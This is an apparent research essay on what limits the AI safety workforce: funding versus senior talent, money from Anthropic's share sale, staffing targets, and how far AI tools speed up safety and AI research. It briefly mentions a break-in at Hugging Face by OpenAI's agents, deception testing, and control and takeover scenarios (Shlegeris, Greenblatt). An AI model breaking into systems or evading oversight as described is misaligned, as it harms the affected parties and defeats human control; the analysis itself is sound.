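| A fifth senior at $400,000 | 19 | $100,000 |
| A fifth senior at $400,000, with the other four raised to match | 17 | Nothing |
| A fifth and a sixth senior at $250,000, and $1 million more | 24 | Nothing |

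If the non-profit has to raise every senior's pay, it can supervise three more juniors but has no money to employ them, so its limit is now money rather than people.

Hiring a good manager could help almost as much as hiring a fifth senior. If the manager enabled each senior to supervise four juniors, the budget would cover 15 juniors instead of 12. But mentors at MATS reported gaining only about 10% from research management, which would be enough to add one junior.

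### How the prevailing answer changed

80,000 Hours began arguing in 2015 that people in effective altruism should worry more about gaps in talent than in funding. Money was becoming easier to find. Open Philanthropy started supporting AI safety that year, according to Coefficient Giving's *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*. In 2018, after disputes over its surveys, 80,000 Hours narrowed the claim to shortages of particular skills.

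Money became a worry again in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) describes its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, as one of effective altruism's leading financial backers. In 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund, whose grantees include independent researchers, was short of money. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* notes that the fund was also short of staff time, partly because its managers kept leaving.

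That year Marius Hobbhahn, who had just founded Apollo Research to test AI models for deception, argued that the field was wasting capable applicants. He guessed that there were two for every post if he counted only people who could contribute within a month of starting, and twenty if he included those who would need up to half a year and decent mentoring. He had no formal method and relied on the applications Apollo was getting and on good people he had seen other employers and programmes reject. He admitted that founding an organisation had biased him.

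Hobbhahn concluded that existing organisations were growing too slowly to employ these people, so the field needed new ones. He suggested that funders give groups of up to five people $100,000 to $300,000 per person for a trial year, even if the group was fairly junior. Such a group would cost at most $1.5 million.

By 2026 the usual answer was again talent. Leaders at a summit on existential risk that February broadly agreed that talent was the binding constraint, although one critic complained that the organisers had partly selected people who already shared their views. "Talent" now mostly meant senior researchers, generalists and grantmakers, whereas Hobbhahn's rejected applicants were mostly people who could have filled research posts.

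These changes roughly followed the supply of money. People tended to call talent scarce when a large donor was looking for projects, and to worry about funding after a donor disappeared. This would make sense if talent and money are usually both close to being the limit.

### What the field spends

Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) puts philanthropic spending on climate change at $9–15 billion in 2023, about 20 times what AI safety received in 2024. This implies $450–750 million for AI safety.

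Coefficient Giving's own AI safety grants came to just under $352 million in 2025. Its capacity-building team gave more than $150 million of that, according to *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, and its technical team was on course for more than $140 million. That leaves at most about $60 million for governance and everything else. The 2026 total will be much higher, since Coefficient Giving committed as much in August alone as in all of 2025.

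Most other funders are far smaller. Astralis Foundation's call for proposals *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, which closed in October 2026, offered about $10 million for work on how countries other than the United States and China can help make AI safe.

At $250,000 a post, $450–750 million would pay for 1,800 to 3,000 people. McAleese counted only 1,100 FTEs, many of them employed by companies or governments. Much of the money must therefore go to other things, such as training and computing, or to people McAleese missed. These totals don't show whether a particular group can afford its next recruit.

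### The money from Anthropic's shares

Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time on 18 November 2026, at $83 each, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, describes three sources of donations, all of which depend on the share price:

- Anthropic has put 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund. They were worth about $74 billion on 23 November, but the company has announced no timetable for giving the money away.
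- Employees have pledged shares worth about $23 billion, by one estimate, and Anthropic's matching contributions would add about $53 billion. Both estimates assume a price of $95, and the shares closed at $87.64 on 23 November.
- The seven founders have pledged 80% of their own shares, worth $112 billion at the initial price. These pledges are not legally binding, and the founders may have to wait up to a year to sell.

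Little of this money is available yet. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and donations can then sit for years in donor-advised funds, which have no annual payout requirement.

Much of the money will also go to other causes. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy across all causes. He assumed that OpenAI would go public as well.

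A small share could still transform AI safety. At the 23 November price, the employees' pledges and Anthropic's matching shares would be worth about $70 billion. If donors gave away a tenth of that each year and 5% of their gifts went to AI safety, the field would get an extra $350 million a year, about as much as Coefficient Giving gave in 2025. Both percentages are invented, but they seem modest for employees of a company that often talks about AI risk.

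At $250,000 a post, $350 million would pay for 1,400 people. With three juniors to each senior, 350 of them would have to be seniors. Perhaps 60 to 150 people in technical AI safety will have six years' experience by the end of 2026, and most of them already supervise others. Donors can spend money on computing or public campaigns without many supervisors, but to hire researchers at anything like that rate, they would have to find seniors elsewhere or accept much thinner supervision.

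### The case for more money

Coefficient Giving still called the field "profoundly underfunded" in October 2025. The comparison with climate change is weak support, because it shows that AI safety gets less money, not that it could use more. Coefficient Giving's account of what it can't itself fund is more convincing.

Good Ventures, Coefficient Giving's largest funding partner, does not fund some projects that Coefficient Giving considers outstanding. These may include certain conservative groups working on AI policy. Policy groups also need donors who match their politics and location, so a European think tank benefits from recognizably European donors. Coefficient Giving estimates that it can usually offer other donors projects two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants.

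Many grantees also want only a minority of their income to come from any one source. Suppose a think tank will take no more than half of its budget from Coefficient Giving. If it raises $500,000 elsewhere, it can accept another $500,000 from Coefficient Giving and pay for four posts instead of two. Until then, it is short of money even though its main funder would give more.

Dependence on one funder can also delay a whole area of work. Coefficient Giving believed that progress in AI was making technical safety research more valuable, but admits it was slow to act on this. It was glad that a smaller fund had been supporting such work in the meantime. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Coefficient Giving probably provides well over half of the field's philanthropic money, so few others can make up for its mistakes.

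The best objection to the view that money is the limit is that the largest funder, Coefficient Giving, can't spend what it has. Its grantmakers say that making one fewer hire leaves money unspent. Coefficient Giving also advises more than 20 donors on AI safety and was looking for more when it made this case, so its estimate of two to five times is partly promotional. Still, its unspent money doesn't help groups that it won't fund or that can't accept more from it.

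New donors may not make the field's income much more secure, either. Dustin Moskovitz, the co-founder of Coefficient Giving, was an early investor in Anthropic, so much of both the old and new funding may depend on the same few companies. Stan points out that Redwood Research, which helped investigate the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, had a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. He argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations."

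Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asked people who knew the field how likely the leading labs were to lose something like 80% of their value within two years. One reported that Claude put the chance at 10%, but said their own guess would have been higher. After a fall of that size, the $70 billion from employees and matching would be worth $14 billion. Another thought this might not matter much, since safety funding would be less valuable if AI had slowed down. That may be true of the field as a whole, but an organisation that had just hired 50 people could still struggle to pay them.

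### The case for people, and for managers

The clearest evidence for a shortage of people is that METR and other employers keep advertising highly paid jobs they already have the money to fill, so a lack of funding can't be their main constraint.

An employer can leave a post empty because its standards are too high or its selection is poor, and some of the people it rejects could probably do the job. A post may also stay open because the pay is still too low. This may be true at METR, which doesn't offer shares. Higher pay would probably bring METR more people, but many of them would come from other safety teams.

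A shortage of management would explain why beginners struggle to find work while employers complain of shortages, because an organisation can't take on juniors without enough supervisors and operations staff. Leadership posts are also hard to fill. In 2026 the research centre Constellation was looking for a chief executive. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* relays accounts of a few organisations that searched for a leader for a long time. It adds that some leadership gaps may be invisible, because a researcher may take over out of duty when nobody suitable applies.

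Hobbhahn replied that the field could develop more mentors. He thought many fairly junior people would already be good mentors, especially those who had managed people elsewhere. He also thought many of the best mentors worked at large labs, where they had little reason to take on newcomers. Before he started Apollo, he had also worried about finding operations staff, but then found plenty of good candidates.

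More people wanted to mentor at MATS than it needed, which partly supports Hobbhahn. But some of them didn't meet its standard, and mentoring someone through a short fellowship is less demanding than managing a permanent employee. Employers probably have more potential supervisors to choose from than they assume, though not as many good ones as he hoped.

### The case for new organisations

Supporters of new organisations can point out that most of the growth in technical AI safety seems to have come from them. There also seems to be plenty for founders to do. Coefficient Giving advertises Project Tailwind by saying there are "critical, unsolved problems that no one owns." One of its grantmakers, Trevor Levin, writes in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* that the field "is full of projects that need a founder."

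It is hard to say whether money, mentoring or founders limited an organisation like Apollo, since it needed all three. Hobbhahn began safety research on the side with a personal grant, then joined MATS, where he developed a research agenda and met some of his first colleagues. His mentor there encouraged him to start Apollo, and philanthropists provided the initial money. He says that Apollo would not exist without MATS.

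The best objection is that founders often come from the same small group as supervisors. If one of the four seniors in the example leaves with three juniors to start an organisation, the old one shrinks from 16 people to 12 and the new one has four, so the total is still 16. The field grows only if the founder used to supervise fewer people, or can attract seniors who would not have joined the old organisation. A founder who had no juniors at a large lab would add three posts, and so would a good manager from outside the field who learned enough to supervise research.

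*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* suggests that there may be enough potential founders but too little support for them. If so, better incubators would help more than another appeal for people to start organizations.

### Whether work at the labs counts

Some people think that adding safety staff at frontier labs does little to reduce risk, or even increases it. If they are right, much of the workforce's apparent growth is not useful. One critic of Kidd's argument for more founders claimed in 2025 that Kimi K2, a Chinese model, was about as well aligned as Anthropic's models, and concluded that safety staff at the leading labs had made little difference. The critic also thought that researchers who worked at a lab came under pressure to understate the risks.

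A reader of *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* takes a similar view. This reader thinks that the field does most of its good by helping people understand what is happening with AI and very little through research, and that it would be good if recruitment produced few new lab employees.

The claim about pressure is plausible, because lab staff depend on their employer for pay and often own its shares. The comparison with Kimi K2 is much weaker, because other companies can copy the safety methods that lab researchers publish. Similar behaviour in two models therefore doesn't show that the research was useless. Labs also decide how to train and release their models, and they need people inside to do the safety work on them. Kidd wants more people at Anthropic working on safeguards for more dangerous models.

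The effect probably varies by job. An engineer who secures model weights does work that nobody outside the company can do, while someone who makes a chatbot slightly more polite, and so easier to sell, may reduce serious risks very little. A count of safety staff that includes both doesn't show this difference.

### Pay, vacancies and beginners

Economists would look for three signs of a labour shortage: fast-rising pay, posts that take longer to fill and beginners who find work easily. AI safety employers' job adverts give the level of pay but rarely show how it has changed, and almost nobody reports how long posts stay open. The last column of the table is therefore a judgement based on incomplete evidence.

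| Employer or role | Pay | Time to fill posts | Beginners' prospects | Likeliest limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier labs | Highest, once shares are included | One security post at Anthropic still open after six months | Poor outside fellowships | Experienced people, or approved headcount |
| Well-funded evaluators | Up to $503,000 at METR | Persistent vacancies | Poor, apart from a few internships | Experienced people |
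| Small technical non-profits | Few figures | No figures | Poor, with several fellows for each post | Supervisors, then money |
| Policy think tanks | Few figures | No figures | Poor, with some fellowships taking 0.5% of applicants | Suitable donors, and people who know both AI and government |
| Government bodies | Fixed bands, well below METR's | Three to six months by the faster US routes | Poor, and often limited by citizenship or vetting | Budgets and hiring rules |
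| Senior operations staff | Few figures | Some long searches | Poor without personal contacts | Experienced people, or employers' failure to recognise them |
| Grantmakers | Few figures | Coefficient Giving often has no second choice | Mixed, as some have joined early in their careers | People, and managers to train them |

Beginners have poor prospects almost everywhere, which rules out a general shortage of people. It doesn't show whether money or supervisors are scarce, because juniors get rejected in either case. The most useful extra figure would be how much money each organisation has set aside for posts it can't fill. In the example, the unspent $1 million shows that supervision is the limit. METR and Coefficient Giving both appear to have money they can't spend on staff or grants as fast as they would like. Nobody has collected this figure from small non-profits, where the argument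 about money matters most.

### Where the positions conflict

Many of these claims can all be true because they are about different employers. METR may lack experienced researchers, while a conservative policy group may have good candidates but no suitable donor. A government institute may have neither the salary budget nor the freedom to hire quickly. The claims about people and management also overlap heavily, since the people employers most want are often those who could manage others.

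Muehlhauser and Scott Alexander disagreed about whether more money would help the technical groups that Coefficient Giving already supports. If the organisations Alexander named would spend the money on things that Coefficient Giving considers worthwhile but not good enough to fund, the dispute may really be about the standard for a grant.

People also disagree about how easily the supply of supervisors can grow. Hobbhahn thinks fairly junior researchers can mentor. If so, funders should back many small new groups and accept that some will fail. Employers think quality would soon suffer, which would make recruiting experienced people from outside a better use of the money. Funders could test this by paying for both approaches and comparing how many juniors from each can work independently after two or three years.

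The dispute about the labs is harder to settle. A better count of staff or vacancies would not resolve it, because someone who thinks lab safety work is useless would not want to remove a hiring bottleneck there.

From 2027, donations from Anthropic employees should provide some evidence about the other disputes. If small groups mainly lack money, they should be able to hire within months of getting new grants, at roughly today's pay. If they mainly lack supervisors, senior researchers' pay will rise, unspent money will accumulate, and beginners will find it as hard as ever to get a job.

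## How many safety researchers would be enough

Nobody has published a credible estimate of how many AI safety researchers would be enough. *How many AI Safety researchers would be enough?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, asked the question when 80,000 Hours put the field at 300 people. Most published forecasts estimate how many researchers there will be rather than how many are needed. *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* projected in 2022 that there could be 1,000 technical researchers by the end of the decade. People who have tried to set a target have started from a ratio, a list of tasks or a scenario.

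### Ratios

The best-known target is for large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues proposed it in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023), and *Science* published the final version in May 2024. They describe a third as comparable to spending on making AI more capable, but they don't calculate what it would cost to solve the nine research problems they list. Those problems include reducing bias and defending against AI-enabled attacks, so the money would pay for more than the AI safety workforce.

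The number of people this implies depends on how much of the money goes on computing. Suppose a lab spends $9 billion a year on research, $7.5 billion of it on computing and $1.5 billion on 1,500 researchers. A third of the total is $3 billion. That would pay for 500 safety researchers if safety research used computing as heavily as other research, or 1,500 if half of the money went on staff.

The choice of whom to count matters even more. If a third of all staff at the four labs in Olson's column worked on safety, that would be about 3,700 people, ten times her figure. A third of the AI developers CSET counted in the United States would be 173,000 people.

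A lab can also raise its ratio without doing any more safety work. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) recommends tracking the number of researchers at frontier companies, because AI tools may let a few people do much of the work, which would leave fewer people to oversee it. Suppose a lab has 1,000 capabilities researchers and 100 safety researchers, and AI lets it cut the first group to 200. The share working on safety rises from 9% to a third, but the lab still has 100 safety researchers.

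Ratios are useful for comparing companies or tracking one company over time. They can't show when there are enough safety researchers, because that depends on how hard the problems are.

Comparisons with older industries have the same weakness. Bengio and colleagues want AI developers to make safety cases (structured arguments that a system's risks are acceptable), as aviation and medical device companies do. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) points to the long history of safety engineering in flight control and nuclear reactors. Nobody seems to have turned these comparisons into a staffing target for AI. That would be hard because pilots and mechanics do safety work as part of their ordinary jobs, and a drug trial tests safety and effectiveness with the same staff. AI safety researchers are also still looking for the kind of established methods these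 industries have.

*A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* (2026) compares the AI safety workforce with the staff of the Nature Conservancy, a conservation charity with 3,000 to 4,000 employees, and the World Health Organization, which has more than 8,000. The comparison shows that the field is small, but the size of a conservation charity is not evidence of how many people a research problem needs.

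### A share of national income

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones models people who give up some consumption now to lower a one-off risk of extinction. The best amount to spend depends on the size of the risk, how much spending reduces it and how much people value the rest of their lives. Jones finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is worthwhile in most scenarios, and that the best amount averages above 8% across his simulations.

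One per cent of American GDP, about $290 billion, would pay for 1.2 million people at $250,000 a post. That is more than twice the number of AI developers CSET counted, so it makes little sense as a staffing target, and Jones doesn't present it as one. In his comparison with Covid-19, the "spending" was mostly lost economic activity. The equivalent for AI might be the cost of delaying a profitable model.

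The percentages also look too high for the assumptions behind them. Jones's baseline is a 1% risk, of which spending could remove at most half. Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of that, or a quarter of a percentage point. At his value of $10 million per life, that reduction is worth $25,000 per person, while a year's GDP is about $85,000 per person. Even the first dollars spent, which are the most effective, would return only about 40 cents each. Yet the March 2025 draft recommends spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years. It appears to count the benefit of all ten years of spending but the cost of only one.

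If the risk were 10%, spending the same year's GDP would reduce it by an amount worth $250,000 per person, and heavy spending would make sense. Jones cites a survey of AI researchers whose median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. The case for spending a lot may well be right, but it depends on guesses about how large the risk is and how far spending can reduce it. In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, the economist Danial Lashkari praised the analysis as simple and transparent but noted huge uncertainty about such parameters.

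### Counting the tasks

Another approach is to list the work and count the people it would take. The table does this for ten developers. Apart from the METR team's size and the number of research problems, the assumptions are invented.

| Task | Assumption | FTEs |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations before release | Six releases a year per developer, each taking ten people four weeks | 50 |
| Evaluators inside companies | Six people per developer, like METR's team at Anthropic | 60 |
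| Annual audits | Eight people for three months per developer | 20 |
| Research | Bengio and colleagues' nine problems, with five approaches to each and teams of eight | 360 |
| Management and operations | One person for every two above | 245 |
| Total | | 735 |

This is about two thirds of the 1,100 FTEs McAleese counted, but the field may still be too small, because the list leaves out policy, security and the lab staff who put research into products. The total also depends mainly on the research row, where the assumptions are weakest. With ten approaches to each problem and teams of 20, research would take 1,800 people and the total would be about 2,900.

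Evaluations and audits are easier to plan because the work grows with the number of developers and releases. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes tiered accreditation for auditors, with extra training for academics and limited technical roles for unaccredited people. Many of these people would work part-time, so the 20 FTEs in the table might be 100 people each working a fifth of full time.

Some of the work that audits require hardly grows with the number of audits. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes a testing system in which evaluators can't directly access a model's parameters and developers can't see exactly which tests the evaluators run. Building it would take a lot of engineering, but many audits could then use it.

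Nobody can make a similar list for research, because the people doing it don't yet know which approaches will work or what further problems they will find.

### From ten people to a national programme

The scenario with the fewest researchers comes from Buck Shlegeris's *Ten people on the inside* (2025). It describes an AI company in a hurry that doesn't take the risk of misaligned AI seriously but employs ten people who do. They have perhaps 3% of the company's computing power and can use only measures that take few resources and don't get in anyone's way. Shlegeris thinks they could still reduce the risk substantially if they were thoughtful, and that every major developer should have some such staff.

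A commenter who drew on experience at Google was more pessimistic. The commenter thought that almost anything useful would change other people's work, although checking the logs of internal AI use afterwards might hardly affect it. The commenter expected the ten safety researchers to get about 0.3% of the computing power, and thought that ten picked at random would probably achieve little, though a very well-chosen ten might achieve something.

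Ten people at each of ten companies would be only 100 in total, but they would have to be at the right companies. By Olson's count, xAI had only two or three safety staff. Shlegeris says one more person adds much less at Anthropic, because so many people there would try to put reasonable safety measures in place. He gives ten as a minimum for a bad situation and doesn't claim it would be enough.

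*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) describes a wider range of scenarios, which differ mainly in how much time governments or companies set aside for safety work. The last column of the table is inferred from the time and support available.

| Plan | Time or support for safety work | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|
| A | About ten years, through strong international cooperation | Newly trained senior researchers as well as existing ones |
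| B | One to three years, secured by the US government | Existing staff and experienced people from other fields |
| C | Two to nine months, from a leading company's head start | Mostly people the company already employs |
| D | Little support from the company | A small internal team |
| E | Almost no dedicated effort | Too few people for technical work, so mainly those who can build political support |

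Greenblatt puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. He concludes that people should work mainly on improving Plans C and D, in which company staff and leaders matter most.

Under the largest proposals, governments would employ many people who don't do research. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) considers a project run by the US government and calls for continuous checks on how difficult alignment is proving to be, which would need permanent evaluators. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) recommends a joint programme by the United States and China. In Scott Alexander's account of it, *Introducing Plan A* (2026), inspectors work at chip factories and data centres, people investigate suspicious behaviour by AI systems, and the AI systems do most of the alignment research. If 100 data centres had 20 inspectors each, those inspectors alone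 would number 2,000, nearly twice McAleese's count of the whole field.

### Diminishing returns

Dividing the total work by what one researcher does today would underestimate how many are needed, even if the estimate of the work were good, because additional researchers usually contribute less than those already there. People repeat one another's work, and those best suited to a problem often start on it first. In models of economic growth, Charles Jones and others make the rate of progress proportional to L^p, where L is the number of researchers and p is usually between 0 and 1. At p = 0.5, tripling the number of researchers multiplies the rate of progress by √3, or about 1.7.

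| p | Progress with three times the people | Progress with ten times the people | People needed to double progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.3 times | 1.8 times | 16 times as many |
| 0.5 | 1.7 times | 3.2 times | 4 times as many |
| 0.75 | 2.3 times | 5.6 times | 2.5 times as many |
| 1 | 3 times | 10 times | 2 times as many |

The same formula shows how expensive it is to hurry. If L₀ people would solve a problem in T₀ years, then solving it in T years takes

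L = L₀ × (T₀/T)^(1/p).

Suppose that 1,100 people would need ten years to do the necessary research, but only two years are available. If the speed of research is proportional to the number of people raised to the power p, the field needs 5,500 people when p is 1, about 9,400 when p is 0.75, and 27,500 when p is 0.5.

Nobody has measured p for AI safety, and the ten-year figure is invented. American biomedical publications grew no faster while the NIH budget was doubling, which suggests that p can be low when a field mostly adds junior staff, although publications are a crude measure of progress. p probably varies by task. Two teams evaluating different models duplicate little of each other's work, while two teams pursuing the same idea for an interpretability tool may duplicate almost all of it. The formula also leaves out training, because it assumes that new people are as good as existing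 ones from the start.

### Two years or ten

The benefit of training new researchers depends on how soon AI becomes transformative, meaning powerful enough to profoundly change the economy and research. Suppose the field takes on 100 extra newcomers each year, starting now, and 40% of them become senior researchers after four years.

| Transformative AI arrives in | New senior researchers by then | Years of senior work they have done |
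|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 0 | 0 |
| 5 years | 80 | 40 |
| 10 years | 280 | 840 |

Ten years allows 21 times as much senior work as five. In two years, the route produces no senior researchers who weren't already in training. Some newcomers would still be useful, because an engineer could spend the first year on courses and fellowships and run experiments in the second.

Some people in the field expect very little time. In *What's the short timeline plan?* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn considered it plausible that AI could replace a top researcher at a leading lab by 2027, and worried that there were few detailed public plans for this. Someone who began a four-year route in 2025 would finish in 2029.

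Experienced people are the obvious alternative. *How much technical talent is there?* (2026) estimated that 403 organisations offering machine-learning consulting had 1,121 highly technical machine-learning researchers (80% confidence interval: 252 to 3,165) among their roughly 3.3 million employees. The study also approached 97 companies about a work trial. Twenty applied, eight were invited and five of those earned at least a conditional recommendation for technical safety work.

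If all 1,121 moved into AI safety, they would more than double the technical workforce, but few are likely to. Five of 97 approaches succeeded, or about 5%, and the same rate would yield about 21 of the 403 organisations. This estimate may be too low, since 12 of the applicants never got a trial. A funder could also hire such companies for particular projects, which would be faster than persuading their staff to change careers.

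*A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* suggests that mid-career professionals could learn enough about AI safety from perhaps a week's reading and a weekend workshop. The proposal is modelled on Praxis, an event whose organisers picked champion debaters from competition results and invited them directly. One reader thought most people need more help than that to understand an unfamiliar worldview. The reader accepted that very short timelines might justify choices that would harm the community in the long run, but wanted people to make that trade-off consciously.

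Short timelines could also make a target number of human researchers obsolete. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) estimates that OpenAI alone could run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million researchers if expert-level AI cost about as much to run as current systems.

### A few excellent people or an industry

Some people in the field think a few excellent researchers matter far more than the total number. Suppose that the best ten of 100 researchers produce half of the field's useful results. Finding ten more like them would then achieve as much as hiring 90 ordinary researchers, and would require far less supervision. This would make any target based on headcount misleading.

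*Industrializing a small field* argues the opposite, that AI safety must quickly turn from a "community" into an "industry". It predicts that far more money will arrive than the field can spend through fellowships and application forms, which makes its proposal to recruit whole research groups more urgent.

The two views differ less than they seem to if nobody can tell in advance who the excellent people are. In the earlier example, a programme that chose 120 of 2,200 applicants missed about 90 of the best 120. A field that wants ten exceptional researchers may therefore have to try out hundreds of people. It could do this partly by recruiting whole research groups with their supervisors.

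Whether headcount or exceptional talent matters more also depends on the work. Evaluations, audits and inspections need many competent people who can follow a method reliably, because even a brilliant inspector can't cover 100 data centres at once. In research where nobody yet knows what method to use, adding ten people with excellent research taste would probably help more than adding 100 juniors.

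## AI systems as part of the safety workforce

AI systems already do some of the work of safety staff. They speed up their users' work and can replace some jobs, but they also create new work because somebody has to check their output.

A single task can show all three effects. Suppose an evaluator has to look for bugs in 10,000 transcripts of a model's test runs, each of which takes ten minutes to read. Reading them all would take 1,667 hours, or about a working year. If an AI system reads them first and flags 200 as suspicious, the evaluator can read those in 33 hours. To estimate how much the AI missed, the evaluator also spends 50 hours reading a random sample of 300 unflagged transcripts. If none of the 300 has a bug, the evaluator can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the unflagged transcripts do.

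The job now takes 83 hours, so the evaluator is 20 times as fast and the employer may not need to hire a second reader. But 50 of those hours are spent on work that didn't exist before, and almost 100 buggy transcripts could still have been missed.

### The speed of a whole project

Few research projects speed up this much, because AI helps with only part of the work. If a share a of a project runs s times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, the whole project runs

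1/((1 − a) + a/s)

times as fast. Suppose a study takes 100 days, of which 80 go on writing code, running standard analyses and drafting (a = 0.8). If AI makes that part ten times as fast (s = 10), it takes 8 days. The other 20 days don't change, so the study takes 28 days and the gain is 3.6 times. Even if the 80 days shrank to nothing, the study would still take 20 days, so the gain can never exceed five.

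| Share of the work that AI speeds up | That part runs twice as fast | Ten times | 100 times | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 80% | 1.7 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 1.9 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |

Choosing the question, judging the results and waiting for computing time are the parts of safety research most likely to stay slow. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reported in August that humans still selected the research goals at AI companies. Computing time differs from the other two limits because smarter agents don't remove it. A team that already uses half of its computing allowance can at most double the number of experiments it runs, however quickly its agents write the code.

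Checking the AI's work reduces the gain further. If checking takes a quarter of the time the work used to take, it adds 20 days to the study, which then takes 48 days. The gain falls from 3.6 times to 2.1 times.

A ten-person team could then do the same amount of research with about five people, two of whom would only check work. It could also keep all ten and do twice as much. AI safety has far more open questions than people, so teams seem more likely to keep everyone, at least while there is money to pay them.

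### Trials, surveys and transcripts

METR ran a randomised trial in early 2025 in which experienced programmers worked on their own open-source projects with and without AI tools. They took 19% longer with AI, according to Simon Willison's *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, and they overestimated the time AI saved them by an average of 40 percentage points. The tools have improved so much since then that the trial is now mainly useful as a warning about self-reports.

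When METR (2026) tried to repeat the trial in late 2025, 30 to 50% of the developers did not submit some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting any task that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI helps most, and probably underestimated the gain. Conffab's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* quotes METR's other reasons for changing the method. More developers were refusing to take part, METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and it could not reliably time people who ran several agents at once.

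Surveys avoid this problem but depend on people's guesses. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, including 87 software engineers and 71 researchers. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median answers to three questions about the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times. METR expected a gap because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. For example, a researcher might quickly build an interactive data dashboard that the project hardly needs.

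Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, so the sample may be unrepresentative. METR also examined seven respondents who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could find public output from only two, and was confident that both were exaggerating. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew how wrong people had been in the first trial.

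The closest thing to a measurement of how much AI speeds up AI safety workers also comes from METR staff. METR (2026) used a language model to analyze 5,305 transcripts from seven of its technical staff, who had used the coding agent Claude Code in January 2026, and estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from a factor of 1.5 to 13, which the researcher who did the analysis calls a soft upper bound. They apply only to work that people chose to give to the agent, so they estimate s, not the total gain. If such tasks used to take up 30% of someone's time, doing them 13 times as fast would make that person only 1.4 times as productive overall.

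Anthropic's figures for its own staff are higher and have risen quickly. In an August 2025 survey, 132 of its engineers and researchers reported a 50% productivity gain, according to The AI Report's *Anthropic Study Reveals AI's Impact on Its Own Engineers' Productivity*. A later survey of 16 people gave an average of 2.5 times, with answers from 1.3 to 8 times. A poll of about 130 people put the gain from the Mythos model at about 4 times.

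METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's use of a staff survey in a risk report and concluded that the results provided little evidence, partly because of the sample size and how Anthropic framed the questions. A reply to *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* adds that the average productivity gain per employee doesn't determine the overall gain. Suppose two people work on a project one after the other for five days each, and AI makes the first seven times as fast but doesn't help the second. Their average speedup is 4 times, but the project takes 5.7 days instead of ten, a speedup of 1.75 times. Redwood Research, which published the original post, would prefer a third party to survey or interview the staff.

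### Two labs, two answers

A small METR team, equivalent to two to three full-time staff, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic from mid-August 2026. The team interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal figures on benchmark scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's combined benchmark have recently been rising 1.9 times as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

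METR guesses that AI caused perhaps 80% of this acceleration and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. On a simple reading, AI alone would then have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its earlier rate. If progress is proportional to the speed of the work, doing a little under half of the work ten times as fast would produce the same increase.

The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the benchmark analysis, and drops to 1.4 if other companies' models are included, as Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). It also covers only well-specified tasks. Outsiders can't check the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that was key to the conclusions, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it did so because the information could help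 other developers speed up.

Still, the result was higher than several well-informed people had expected. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a gain of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which is roughly a doubling of the pace, plausibly caused by AI. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version.

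By contrast, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of the company's AI research, although AI is automating some components. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that AI wrote most of Google's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute.

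These two figures are compatible, because a person can direct a change without typing any of it. The 88% is also roughly what one would expect if AI had not yet sped up the whole process much. If every change used to take the same effort, handing the other 12% entirely to AI would multiply the total speed by at most 1.14. Any larger gain would have to come from people getting faster at the 88%.

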